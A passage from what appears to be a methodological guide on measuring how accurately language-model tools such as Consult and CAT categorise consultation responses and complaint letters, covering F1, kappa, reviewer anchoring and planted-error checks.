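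The Department for Transport cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues that shows how these errors add up. A model generated themes and assigned them to responses, and the researchers compared the results with themes that people had written and assigned. The best score was 0.45 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. In the department's own test, where CAT assigned themes that people had written, it scored 0.75. The data and models differed, and models have improved since 2024, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the errors' effect, but even a better model can't assign a category that isn't on its list.

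### "None of these"

One remedy is to let the model answer "none of these". In the Scottish test, Consult could choose "Other", for a reason that the list didn't cover, or "No Reason Given". It used "Other" far less often than the reviewers, who could see and change its choices (47 times against 793).

Consult also used "No Reason Given" 1,086 times, compared with 723 for the reviewers. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed "No Reason Given". Consult sometimes appears to have recorded that a response gave no reason when it gave one that wasn't on the list. The equivalent error in a complaints office would be to record that a letter contained no complaint because the complaint didn't fit a listed category.

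Not all 793 uses of "Other" point to a gap in the list. Reviewers told Makinson and colleagues that they sometimes chose it because they wanted somewhere to put negative responses or had overlooked an existing theme. When they looked again, they found that Consult's longer list had covered most of these responses before the final merging. Consult had therefore found many of the themes, but lost them when it and the officials shortened the list.

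An office can test the "none of these" option with little extra work by adding letters that fit none of the ten categories to its run on past cases and counting how many the model still assigns to one of them. The instruction should define "none of these" as carefully as any other category, with examples. During the pilot, specialists should write a short note each time they choose it, since several similar notes may mean that the office needs a new category.

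### Small changes in the instruction

The Department for Transport found that minor changes to CAT's prompts altered its results. When the team switched to a newer model, it had to rewrite the prompts and test them again.

Najera and colleagues tested how the wording of a task affects the themes a model proposes. They gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods certain shops must stock, and worded the task in five ways. GPT-5.4 produced between 196 and 288 themes, depending on the wording. The choice of model made a bigger difference. Pairs of theme lists from the same model shared 13% of their labels on average, while pairs from different models shared only 3%. Only identical labels counted as shared, so two names for the same idea didn't match. The researchers also ran each wording only once per model, so some of the variation may be chance.

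All four models were still good at telling whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. An office that tested only this task would have concluded that the models performed about equally well.

A fixed list of categories prevents most of this variation, because the model can't make up new names. When the researchers gave the models a list of 17 categories written by experts, the deeper disagreements between models largely disappeared. The researchers don't take this agreement as proof that the models read the comments correctly. Every model can give the same single label to a comment that makes three arguments. That label may be enough for routing, but an office that reports what people complain about would lose the other two arguments.

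Even with a fixed list of categories, changing the instruction from "choose the main subject" to "choose the subject that needs action" could send the letter about the permit to a different team. This is a reason to repeat the run on past cases after every edit, even one that looks trivial.

### Whether the model's confidence can pick out errors

Specialists could spend their time on the model's doubtful proposals if the office had a way to identify them. One possible indicator is the probability that the model calculates for each word, or part of a word, that it generates. The Department for Transport expected these probabilities to be lower when CAT assigned a theme wrongly, but they were close to 1 for every true-or-false answer the team tested, including ones that reviewers judged wrong. The department's explanation is that the number measures how likely the model is to produce the word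 "True" after that prompt, not how likely the theme is to be present.

The department now shows users a range around each theme's overall frequency, calculated by repeatedly resampling the responses. The range shows how much the frequency might vary with a different set of responses. It doesn't account for the model's errors or identify which letters a specialist should check again.

Another approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) gives a typical second prompt for this, which requests only a number between 0 and 1. These scores can be useless. For example, every model in Gupta's test was overconfident, and GPT-4o-mini with examples gave a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but got only 45.9% right.

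Gupta then adjusted the scores using tickets with known answers. For GPT-4o-mini, this changed the score for every ticket from 1.000 to 0.480, which matched the model's average accuracy but still didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Assuming that a wrong route costs five times as much as having a person sort the ticket, Gupta calculated that automatic routing would be worthwhile only if the proposal was at least 80% likely to be right. With the adjusted scores, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt would have sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth would have routed only 19 of 1,000 automatically.

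Confidence scores can work when they come from a different kind of system. In the same study, a simple trained classifier routed only the tickets where its confidence score was at least 0.60, and people sorted the rest. This cut wrong routes from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%. But the classifier had learned the categories from tens of thousands of labelled tickets, which few offices have.

Newer language models may do better, as Gupta's were small and had no definitions to work from. *Beyond Hard Labels* notes that a model's stated confidence can be useful, but that its reliability depends on the model, the task and how the model is asked. Models also tend to repeat a few numbers. If half of all proposals score 95, the office can't use the score to choose among them. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a partial fix.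 When a model writes "95", it has also calculated probabilities for the other digits it could have written, and software can use these to produce a more finely graded score. This breaks the ties, but an office would still have to check that the low scores fall on the wrong answers.

Disagreement between models looks more promising. Gupta used the share of eight model and prompt combinations that gave the same answer as a confidence score. When one right and one wrong proposal were picked at random, the right one had the higher score 59% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score could help specialists decide what to read first, but it would miss far too many errors to help them decide what to skip. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three human coders and found that the models tended to disagree on the same texts as careful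 people did. The complaints office could expect such disagreement over the letter about the permit, because it concerns both a delay and a rude official.

Disagreement between models may be more useful for improving the category list than for finding individual errors. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) ranks categories by how much models disagree when using them, so that experts can revise the most difficult definitions first. High disagreement doesn't mean that a category or any particular label is wrong. If models in the complaints office often disagreed about whether to use "Delay" or "Payments", the two definitions would probably overlap, and rewriting them would help the specialists too.

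None of these signals can flag a letter that every model gets wrong in the same way. A contained pilot doesn't have to rely on them, because specialists check every proposal. The office can record the stated confidence and any disagreement without showing them to the specialists, then count at the end how many errors these signals would have flagged.

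## Measuring proposed categories against specialists' judgement

Before an office can count a model's mistakes, it needs reference labels, which are the categories that specialists give to a set of submissions. The office treats these labels as the right answers and scores the model's proposals against them, so careless labelling makes every score unreliable.

### Making the reference labels

The complaints office could draw a random sample of letters and ask two specialists to categorise each one, without seeing the model's proposal or each other's answer. If they agree, their answer becomes the reference label. If they don't, a third specialist, preferably a senior one, reads the letter and decides. The office should keep the two original answers to record how often specialists disagree.

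Some of that disagreement is error. A specialist who has read sixty letters since lunch may miss something on the second page. But two people could read the letter about the carer's parking permit carefully and still choose different categories. One may define "Staff conduct" more broadly, or may know that the conduct team would only pass the letter on to permits. Some letters fit two categories, and for those the reference label is a convention the office has chosen.

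How much reviewers disagree depends heavily on the material. The Incubator for AI tested Consult on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits, with two reviewers assigning themes to each of 17,000 answers. They chose identical sets of themes 65% of the time, and their average agreement was 0.71 on the F1 scale from 0 to 1. For answers sent through a campaign website, it was about 0.48. Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the same reviewers, then 0.86 in a later round with one reviewer per answer. Experts may have improved the themes between the rounds, but when a score nearly doubles, an office should still find out who supplied the reference labels, and how, before it trusts either score.

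The people who make the labels should know the casework. The Department for Transport cites a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues in which trained annotators agreed with each other on about 79% of texts and crowdsourced workers on about 56%. ChatGPT agreed with itself 97% of the time, which shows consistency but not accuracy. To test CAT, the department used labels from two of its researchers for three questions, and labels made at the Alan Turing Institute with help from crowdsourced workers for the other eight. It attributes some of the variation in CAT's scores to differences in the quality of these labels, and considers a perfect score practically impossible in many cases.

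### Scoring the urgency flag

In the invented complaints office, specialists marked 80 of the 4,000 letters as urgent. Suppose the model also flags 80 letters, but the specialists marked only 40 of those.

| | Urgent, according to specialists | Not urgent, according to specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the letter | 40 | 40 |
| Model doesn't flag it | 40 | 3,880 |

The model and the specialists agree on 3,920 letters, or 98%, but this doesn't show that the model flags the right letters. A model that never flagged anything would also score 98%, because it would be right about all 3,920 ordinary letters.

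Recall and precision leave out the ordinary letters that nobody flagged:

- Recall = urgent letters flagged ÷ all urgent letters = 40 ÷ 80 = 50%
- Precision = urgent letters flagged ÷ all letters flagged = 40 ÷ 80 = 50%

Precision and recall are equal here only because the model flags exactly as many letters as the specialists do. Recall matters most to the people who write in, because half of those who could come to harm would wait in the normal queue. Precision matters to the specialists, because half of the letters in their urgent pile wouldn't be urgent.

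F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With precision and recall both at 50%, F1 is 0.50. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure, so a model can't get a good score by doing well on only one. If the model flagged all 4,000 letters, recall would be 100% and precision 2%. Their ordinary average would be 51%, but F1 would be 0.04.

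Cohen's kappa starts from agreement instead and corrects it for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the model and the specialists would agree if the model flagged 2% of letters at random. The specialists also mark 2%, so both would mark the same letter as urgent 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both would leave a letter unmarked 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time, which adds up to 96.08%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this model is about halfway between the two, while the model that never flags anything scores 0.

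The rules of thumb for describing kappa values in words conflict. A kappa of 0.49 is "moderate" agreement on a scale that the Department for Transport credits to Cohen, but on McHugh's stricter scale "moderate" begins at 0.60. Neither scale reflects what happens to the people whose letters the model missed.

Kappa also depends on how common the category is. If half of all letters were urgent, and the model and the specialists each marked half, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96. For this reason the department, following McHugh, recommends reporting plain agreement alongside kappa. In the department's own test where CAT's F1 was 0.75, the tool's agreement with the researchers was 93%, but kappa was 0.71. Agreement was high partly because the tool and the researchers made a yes-or-no decision about every theme for every response, and most of the answers were no.

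The kappa between two specialists on the same letters is a better guide for judging a model's kappa than any general scale. In one study the department reviewed, by Kirsten and colleagues (2024), kappa between human researchers ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 and fell as the material became more complex and the category lists longer. A model kappa of 0.65 would be good on the hardest of those tasks but poor on the easiest.

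### What each error costs

A missed urgent letter is worse than a false alarm, but neither F1 nor kappa reflects this. Suppose the office changes the instructions so that the model flags letters more readily, and it now flags 400 letters, including 76 of the 80 urgent ones.

| Model | Urgent letters found | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 98% | 0 | – | 0% | 0 |
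| Flags 80 letters | 40 | 98% | 0.49 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Flags 400 letters | 76 | 92% | 0.29 | 19% | 95% | 0.32 |

The new instructions score worse on agreement, kappa, precision and F1, but they cut the number of missed urgent letters from 40 to 4. They also produce 284 more false alarms, or about eight for each of the 36 extra urgent letters found. The new instructions are therefore better if missing an urgent letter is at least eight times as bad as flagging an ordinary one. If a specialist takes ten minutes to read and set aside a false alarm, eight of them take 80 minutes. Most people would think that a reasonable amount of time to spend finding someone who could come to harm.

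The calculation treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which stops being true once there are so many that flagged letters have to queue. Over eight weeks, 400 flags is about ten per working day, which a small team could probably read on the day they arrive. Before the test, the office and people who know what happens to the letters should agree roughly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed letter. Otherwise somebody will be tempted to choose a ratio that favours the model they already like.

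The ten subject categories need separate figures too, because overall accuracy can hide poor results in a small category. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 letters are about discrimination and the model recognises only 30 of them. If it puts 3,570 of the other 3,900 letters in the right category, its overall accuracy is 90%. If it recognised none of the discrimination letters, its overall accuracy would still be just over 89%.

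Recall for the category shows that the model put 70 letters in the wrong place, but the office also needs to know where they went. A confusion matrix shows this in a table, with the specialists' categories down the side and the model's across the top. The accuracy figure would include the same 70 errors wherever the letters went, but the consequences could differ. If all 70 went to the staff conduct team, which already passes such letters to the right colleagues, the result might be a day's delay. If they went to "General feedback", which nobody answers, someone could lose the chance to bring a claim in time.

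### The Scottish consultation

A consultation response can have several themes, so a proposal can be partly right. Makinson and colleagues dealt with this in their evaluation of Consult for the Scottish Government by calculating F1 for each response and then averaging. For one response, the formula comes to:

F1 = 2 × themes in common ÷ (number of Consult's themes + number of the reviewer's themes)

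If the letter about the permit were a consultation response, and Consult proposed "Delay" where the reviewer chose "Delay" and "Staff conduct", its F1 would be 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.67. Every response counts equally in the average, regardless of its length or number of themes. The average excludes responses without any themes, because the formula would divide by zero. When a letter can have only one category, as in the complaints office, it scores either 0 or 1, and the average is the share of letters in the right category.

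The Scottish consultation received over 2,000 responses, and the evaluation covered six of its questions. One of six reviewers checked each answer, and could see and change the themes Consult had assigned. Seeing the themes first probably raised agreement. The average F1 was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.77, and reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The interval is narrow because there were so many answers, and it accounts for sampling variation but not for reviewers' mistakes.

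In an earlier test of Consult, two reviewers agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.81 and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. Consult's figures in Scotland are slightly lower, but they come from a different consultation, so the comparison is only rough.

Reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. By their standard, Consult missed themes about twice as often as it wrongly assigned them. The average F1 doesn't show this imbalance or how much the errors varied by theme, but the published counts for Question 2 can be used to calculate precision and recall for individual themes.

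| Theme | Consult's total | Removed | Added | Reviewers' total | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 84 | 16 | 250 | 74% | 94% |
| B | 277 | 18 | 70 | 329 | 94% | 79% |
| C | 109 | 2 | 35 | 142 | 98% | 75% |
| D | 61 | 13 | 14 | 62 | 79% | 77% |
| F | 53 | 11 | 29 | 71 | 79% | 59% |
| J | 6 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 83% | 50% |

Consult assigned theme A too often and themes B and C too rarely. It found 94% of the answers that belonged under A but only half of those under J, although only ten answers belonged under J, so that figure could easily be due to chance. An office could use results like these to decide which definitions to rewrite first, probably starting with A and B, which together account for about half of all the changes.

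Makinson and colleagues argue that the order of the themes matters more for policy than the exact counts, and describe Consult's rankings as near-identical to the reviewers'. This is mostly fair. In four of the six questions, themes moved by less than one place on average, and in the other two by slightly more. But in four questions one theme moved four or five places, out of lists of 12 to 18. The most common theme changed even in question 2, which had the smallest average shift. Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277, but after review B had 329 and A had 250.

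### The Independent Water Commission

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence in 2025. Its staff used Consult to help identify themes in the written answers, after comparing the tool with human reviewers on a sample (Independent Water Commission, 2025). Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and campaign groups individually. The test is therefore evidence only about answers to set questions, and an office that receives long letters with attachments can't assume it would get the same results.

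There were two groups of reviewers this time. Consult's F1 was 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups' F1 with each other was 0.74, according to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The press release gives more prominence to another comparison, in which Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55%.

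These two percentages don't measure the same thing, because Consult had two chances to match somebody and each group had only one. A third group of people, with judgement no better or worse than the others', would have the same advantage in Consult's place. For example, if all three groups agreed on 40 out of 100 responses, and each pair alone agreed on another 15, every pair would agree on 55, just as the real groups did. But the third group would match at least one of the others on 40 + 15 + 15 = 70 responses.

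The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page reports that reviewers made no changes to Consult's themes for 64% to 69% of responses, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 55% agreement between the groups. If 64% and 69% are the two groups' separate figures, both exceed 55%, though by far less than 83% does.

If all the percentages cover the same responses, they can also be used to estimate how often Consult and both groups agreed. Consult matched one group on 64% of responses and the other on 69%. Adding these gives 133%, which counts twice the responses on which Consult matched both groups. Consult matched at least one group on 83%, so it matched both on about 50%. The groups agreed with each other on 55%, so on about 5% they agreed with each other but not with Consult. All three gave different answers on about 12%.

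The 5% is the most interesting of these figures for an office looking for real mistakes. The model is probably wrong when two reviewers separately reach the same answer and it proposes something else, whereas if all three differ, the response may just be hard to categorise. The true share of clear mistakes could well be higher, since the reviewers appear to have started from Consult's suggestions and may have let some errors through.

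That starting point also weakens the comparison between Consult and the human groups, even if it had no effect on the reviewers' judgement. Suppose two editors each change 35 sentences in the same 100-sentence text, with no overlap. Each version would match the original on 65 sentences but match the other version on only 30. This would not show that the original was better than the edited versions. Similarly, two groups that correct Consult's themes separately can easily agree less with each other than with Consult. The Department for Work and Pensions test has the same problem, so its finding that Consult agreed with reviewers more closely than they did with each other is weaker than it looks. For a proper baseline, an office needs specialists who categorise the submissions from scratch.

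### When the totals are right and the cases are wrong

Consult and CAT exist to produce totals. Consult has supported 38 live consultations across ten departments, according to the Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping*. Officials usually need a sense of which arguments came up most in a consultation. The Independent Water Commission, for example, asked people what they most wanted from the water system and received 361 written answers from those who chose "other". It reported the five most common themes, beginning with nationalisation at 19% and safe and clean water at 16%. One misread answer would change a theme's share by about 0.3 percentage points. Errors could still affect the order lower down, since only about four answers separated the third theme from the fourth, but a recommendation seems unlikely to depend on that.

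The Department for Transport designed CAT with this tolerance in mind. Because people choose whether to answer a consultation, the results don't represent the public anyway, and the department recommends phrases like "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. It therefore concentrates reviewers' time on the list of themes, accepts some errors when CAT assigns themes to responses, and makes a formal check of those assignments optional.

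A complaints office can't do the same, as theme D in the Scottish table shows. Consult counted 61 answers under D and the reviewers counted 62, but the reviewers had removed the theme from 13 answers and added it to 14 others, so Consult had been wrong about 27. In a consultation, these errors nearly cancel out and the total is fine. If D were a category in the complaints office, 13 letters would have gone to a team that couldn't help, and 14 that the team should have received would have gone elsewhere, even though the monthly chart of complaints by subject would have looked right.

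A ranking of themes can be correct even if the model's errors don't cancel out. If a model misses a fifth of the answers under every theme, the themes stay in the same order. In casework triage, the same error rate would mean missing letters from a fifth of the people who write about each subject.

The partial credit in F1 causes a similar difficulty. If Consult finds two of the three themes in an answer, it scores 0.8, which seems reasonable when the purpose is to count arguments. But when a letter has to go to one team, the missing theme might be the only one that needed action. An average F1 of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean that 76% of letters would reach the right team. The share could be higher or lower, so the office has to measure it directly.

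Staff also misroute letters, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from a model. Operators at the agency that Beskorovainyi studied made so many errors that a model could make fewer and still make many. But people may be worse off with a model even if its error rate is the same as the staff's, because some errors do more harm than others. Specialists may disagree mostly about letters that either of two teams could handle, while a model with the same score may send some clear letters to the wrong team.

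The complaints office can check for this by collecting the letters on which its two specialists agreed but the model proposed a different category. Somebody who knows the casework should read each one and write down what would have happened if nobody had corrected the category, such as a day's delay, a missed deadline or no reply at all. This takes an afternoon for a few dozen letters, and the office will learn more about the risk to individual people than it would from calculating F1 more precisely.

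## How specialists check proposals, and what seeing them first does

The specialists who make the reference labels do blind checks, meaning they categorise letters without seeing the model's proposals. In a live pilot, specialists do visible checks, in which they see the proposal beside the letter and accept or amend it. The complaints office needs visible checks to stop a wrong proposal from moving a case, and blind checks to find out how good the proposals are.

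Blind checks cost more. In the agency that Beskorovainyi studied, staff took 22.5 minutes per letter on their own and 10.25 minutes with a suggestion to confirm. At those speeds, checking 400 letters, or a tenth of the complaints office's eight weeks of mail, would take this long:

| Check | Specialist time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible check | 68 hours | How often a specialist changes the proposal |
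| Blind check by one specialist | 150 hours | How often the proposal matches the choice of someone who hasn't seen it |
| Blind checks by two specialists | 300 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | The same, and how often specialists agree with each other |

A silent run supplies one blind check per letter with almost no extra work. Once the pilot is live, blind checks duplicate work, and the office will be tempted to drop them and report how often specialists accept the proposals, which the log already records. But the log doesn't show whether a specialist accepted a proposal because it was right, because it was defensible and not worth changing, or because they barely looked at it.

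### CAT's blind and visible scores

The Department for Transport scored CAT's assignment of themes in a blind test and a visible one. In the blind test, people had already labelled about 9,100 responses to 11 questions without seeing CAT's output. In the visible test, social researchers looked at CAT's themes for 720 responses to seven other questions and changed any they disagreed with.

| | Blind | Visible |
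|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Too much else changed between the tests to attribute the rise of 0.18 in F1 to anchoring. The questions were different. People wrote the themes for the blind test, while CAT drafted those for the visible test and officials revised them. The department had also upgraded the models and improved the method by the time of the driving test consultation, which supplied 600 of the 720 responses.

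The two tests also differed in who made the labels. In the blind test, CAT's F1 averaged 0.82 on the three questions labelled by the department's researchers and 0.72 on the eight with crowdsourced labels. Better labels could therefore explain some of the rise, even if the researchers in the visible test were not anchored.

Most of the rise is in precision. In the blind test, CAT assigned many themes that people hadn't, whereas reviewers in the visible test removed very few themes. Anchoring would produce this pattern, because a reviewer who would never have thought of a theme may keep it if it seems defensible. Better models and clearer themes could also produce it.

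Two small comparisons, each with 50 responses, make anchoring more plausible. For one question about national transport strategy, the department's researchers worked blind. Kappa was 0.77 between two researchers and 0.60 between CAT and the researchers. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, where researchers corrected CAT's themes, kappa was 0.75 between researchers and 0.92 between CAT and the researchers. The researchers agreed with each other about as much in both cases, so the Kharkiv answers probably weren't much easier to categorise. Kharkiv was also the first live pilot, so later upgrades probably don't explain CAT's high score there. Still, the samples are too small and the questions too different to show how large the effect is.

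### The same texts with and without suggestions

To measure anchoring properly, researchers have to hold the texts, model and categories constant and change only what people see. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five crowdworkers chose labels for each excerpt from a list of 20, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

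GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unaided group's labels and 0.79 when measured against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases, so the model hadn't improved. The score for Llama, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

Without help, a majority of people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When people saw the suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. Highlighting the suggestions in advance increased unanimity the most, raising the share chosen by all five people from 8% without help to 38%. An office that wants independent judgement shouldn't fill in the category field before the specialist has read the letter.

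Seeing the suggestions also changed what people found in the excerpts. The group that saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19 excerpts in which somebody said they had based their vaccine decision on data, while the unaided group found only four.

People who had GPT-4's suggestions were more confident in their answers but took longer, between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without. Some of the extra time may have gone on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. Even so, suggestions may not save time in other offices as they did in Beskorovainyi's agency.

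The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made people's answers worse, because the labels are a matter of interpretation and the suggestions may have helped some people notice a theme they would otherwise have missed. Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that crowdworkers may be easier to influence than people who know the subject. The effect isn't a constant, so subtracting 0.32 from the scores of Consult or CAT would be wrong. But an effect this large is a good reason not to treat a check made with the suggestions in view as a measure of accuracy.

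The complaints office could run a similar experiment on 400 of its own letters. Two specialists would categorise each letter, with one chosen at random to see the model's proposal and the other working blind. Suppose the blind specialist chose the same category as the model for 320 letters and the other specialist did so for 360. The difference of 40 letters would estimate how much seeing the proposal increases agreement with it. To find out whether this helps or harms, a senior specialist could read the letters on which the two disagreed, without knowing who had chosen which category. If the senior specialist mostly sided with the person who had worked blind, the proposals would be causing more errors than they prevented.

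### The DWP consultation

The largest published test of Consult used only visible checks. In the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits and employment support, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses in two phases. The interface showed them each response with Consult's themes already ticked.

| Phase | Responses | Comparison | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
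| Two reviewers per response | 17,000 | Reviewer with reviewer | 65% | 0.710 |
| One reviewer per response | 70,738 | Consult with reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's themes were more similar to the reviewers' themes than the reviewers' themes were to each other. This is arithmetically correct, but it does little to support the further claim that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

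As in the water test, every reviewer edited Consult's answer, which favours Consult. In the second phase, reviewers changed the themes for 27% of responses. If two people each changed 27% independently, Consult would match each of them on 73% of responses, but only 53% would be left unchanged by both (0.73 × 0.73).

A much worse tool could also do better than the reviewers in the same comparison. If each reviewer changed half of the tool's answers, the tool would match each reviewer 50% of the time, but both reviewers would leave the same answer unchanged only 25% of the time. The reviewers could agree with each other more often than with the tool only if they made the same corrections often enough.

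The theme lists also changed between phases, because policy experts gave further feedback on them. Clearer themes might also have helped two reviewers agree more often, but only one reviewer checked each response after the change, so this could not be tested. After the consultation closed, a further check of 3,400 responses, again with one reviewer per response, gave an F1 of 0.849.

Anchoring doesn't always prevent extensive changes. The first reviewers of the campaign answers also saw Consult's themes, but their F1 score against the tool was below 0.5, so they must have changed many of the themes.

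In the main consultation, reviewers added 19,047 themes in the second phase and removed only 6,498. The additions suggest that they read closely enough to notice what was missing, but the low number of removals could also mean that they tended to leave doubtful themes ticked.

In a fairer comparison, the Department for Transport had three crowdworkers label each of eight questions without seeing CAT's output. On every question, kappa was higher between CAT and the workers than among the workers, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. This counts in CAT's favour, since nobody had edited anybody else's answers. But crowdworkers make mistakes that lower their agreement with each other, so a tool that makes slightly fewer mistakes will agree with them slightly more than they agree with each other. Two of the department's own researchers labelled one question blind, and they agreed with each other clearly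 more than with CAT.

So a model may well match crowdworkers, but neither department's figures show that it matches specialists.

### Nineteen seconds per response

Reviewers in the DWP test took a median of 19 seconds to check a response. Makinson and colleagues report a median of 23 seconds in the Scottish test. In both tests, more than three-quarters of the checks took less than a minute. The software timed each check from when a reviewer first saw one response to when they first saw the next. The figures therefore include interruptions, though a few long breaks make little difference to a median.

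A nineteen-second check isn't necessarily careless, since many responses were only a sentence or two and reviewers spent longer on longer ones. In Scotland, the responses they checked in under five seconds averaged 12 words, and those that took over a minute averaged 138. Reviewers also made more changes when they took longer, but longer responses have more themes to get wrong, so this is weak evidence of careful checking.

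The fastest checks in the DWP test are harder to explain. Responses checked in under five seconds averaged 14 words, and reviewers made an average of 0.4 changes to each. Most adults would need three or four seconds to read 14 words, which leaves very little time to compare them with a list of themes and click. Perhaps these reviewers had memorised the list, or the recorded times left out some of the work.

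Two-second checks in the log give a manager reason to worry, but a reasonable checking time doesn't show that people catch errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures labelled as AI output, some of them deliberately wrong. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on the wrong figures and 55 on the right ones. They also took as long when they judged a figure wrongly as when they judged it correctly. In a fuller analysis, people who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors but also changed more figures that were right.

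The medians also don't measure time saved, since neither evaluation timed reviewers working on the same responses without Consult. They would be a poor basis for planning the complaints pilot too. Checking 4,000 letters would take about 26 hours at 23 seconds each, but 667 hours at ten minutes each. An office that staffed its pilot on the consultation figures would not give its specialists enough time to read most of the letters properly.

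### Planted errors

An office can measure how well its specialists catch errors by inserting some wrong proposals and counting how many they correct. Beck and colleagues did essentially this with tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants saw each table with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong.

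How many errors people caught depended on the type of error:

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or row | about 77% |
| A figure that broke one of the definition rules | 31% |

The rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. Participants also rejected correct answers. One table contained a correct figure, but recognising it as correct required understanding two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and 21% of participants accepted it.

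Everyone in this experiment saw a suggested figure, so it can't show how many errors people would have made without one. The 31% may reflect difficult rules more than trust in AI. Specialists would know the rules better than crowdworkers, so they would probably do better. But a wrong category in casework is often this harder kind of error. If a letter that belongs under "Staff conduct" is labelled "Delay", the label doesn't look wrong on the screen, and the specialist has to remember how the office defines the two categories to notice the error.

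Suppose blind checks at the complaints office show that 10% of the 4,000 proposals are wrong, and tests with planted errors show that specialists catch 60% of wrong proposals.

- Wrong proposals: 10% of 4,000 = 400
- Errors caught: 60% of 400 = 240
- Errors remaining: 400 − 240 = 160

After checking, 4% of letters would still have the wrong category. The office could also count correct proposals that specialists change to a wrong category. If they did this to 2% of the 3,600 correct proposals, it would add 72 errors, for a total of 232. The office can estimate this rate by including correct proposals in the test and counting how many of them the specialists change.

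The result is only useful if the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. Suppose that half of the 400 wrong proposals are obvious, and specialists catch 80% of them, while the other half depend on a definition, and specialists catch 30%. They would catch 220 and miss 180. An office that planted only obvious errors would measure a catch rate of 80% and expect specialists to miss only 80. The run on past cases is a better source of test errors, because it shows which categories the model confuses and how often.

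To plant an error, the office takes a closed letter that two specialists put in the same category without seeing a proposal, attaches a wrong but believable category and puts a copy among the day's work. Because the letter is closed, a missed error can't delay anyone's case. The software has to keep these copies out of the real queues, and specialists who might remember the original shouldn't receive them. Staff should know that the office will plant errors during the pilot, but not in which letters. A secret test would feel like a trap, and staff may start changing proposals just to be safe.

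Knowing about the test may make people more alert, so the measured catch rate could be somewhat too high. Beck and colleagues found no sign that early errors put people on guard. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong did about as well on the next seven as those whose first three were all right. But that was one short task with ten tables, and a specialist might check less carefully after six weeks of mostly correct proposals. The complaints office should therefore plant errors in the last weeks of the pilot as well as the first.

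### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The design of the form can also affect how often people disagree with the model. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends cases to immigration officials, who reportedly had to give more explanation to reject a recommendation than to accept it. This may be sensible, since a department wants to know why its staff overrule a tool, but it also means a tired official with many cases left can save time by agreeing.

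Beck and colleagues tested something close to this. Half of their participants could just mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. But they also changed fewer correct figures, so overall they were no less accurate. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half.

That is often a bad trade-off in casework. If a specialist leaves an urgent letter unflagged to avoid typing an explanation, someone could come to harm, whereas an unnecessary flag takes a colleague ten minutes to deal with. The wish to avoid paperwork is also stronger in daily work than in a ten-table experiment.

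A complaints specialist who rejects a category has to choose another, because the office still has to route the letter. The office can let specialists do this with a single click from a list of ten, without requiring an explanation. If it wants reasons, it can ask for short ones in a random sample of both acceptances and rejections. A specialist who knows that the proposal is wrong but isn't sure which category is right should be able to pass the letter to a colleague without choosing one.

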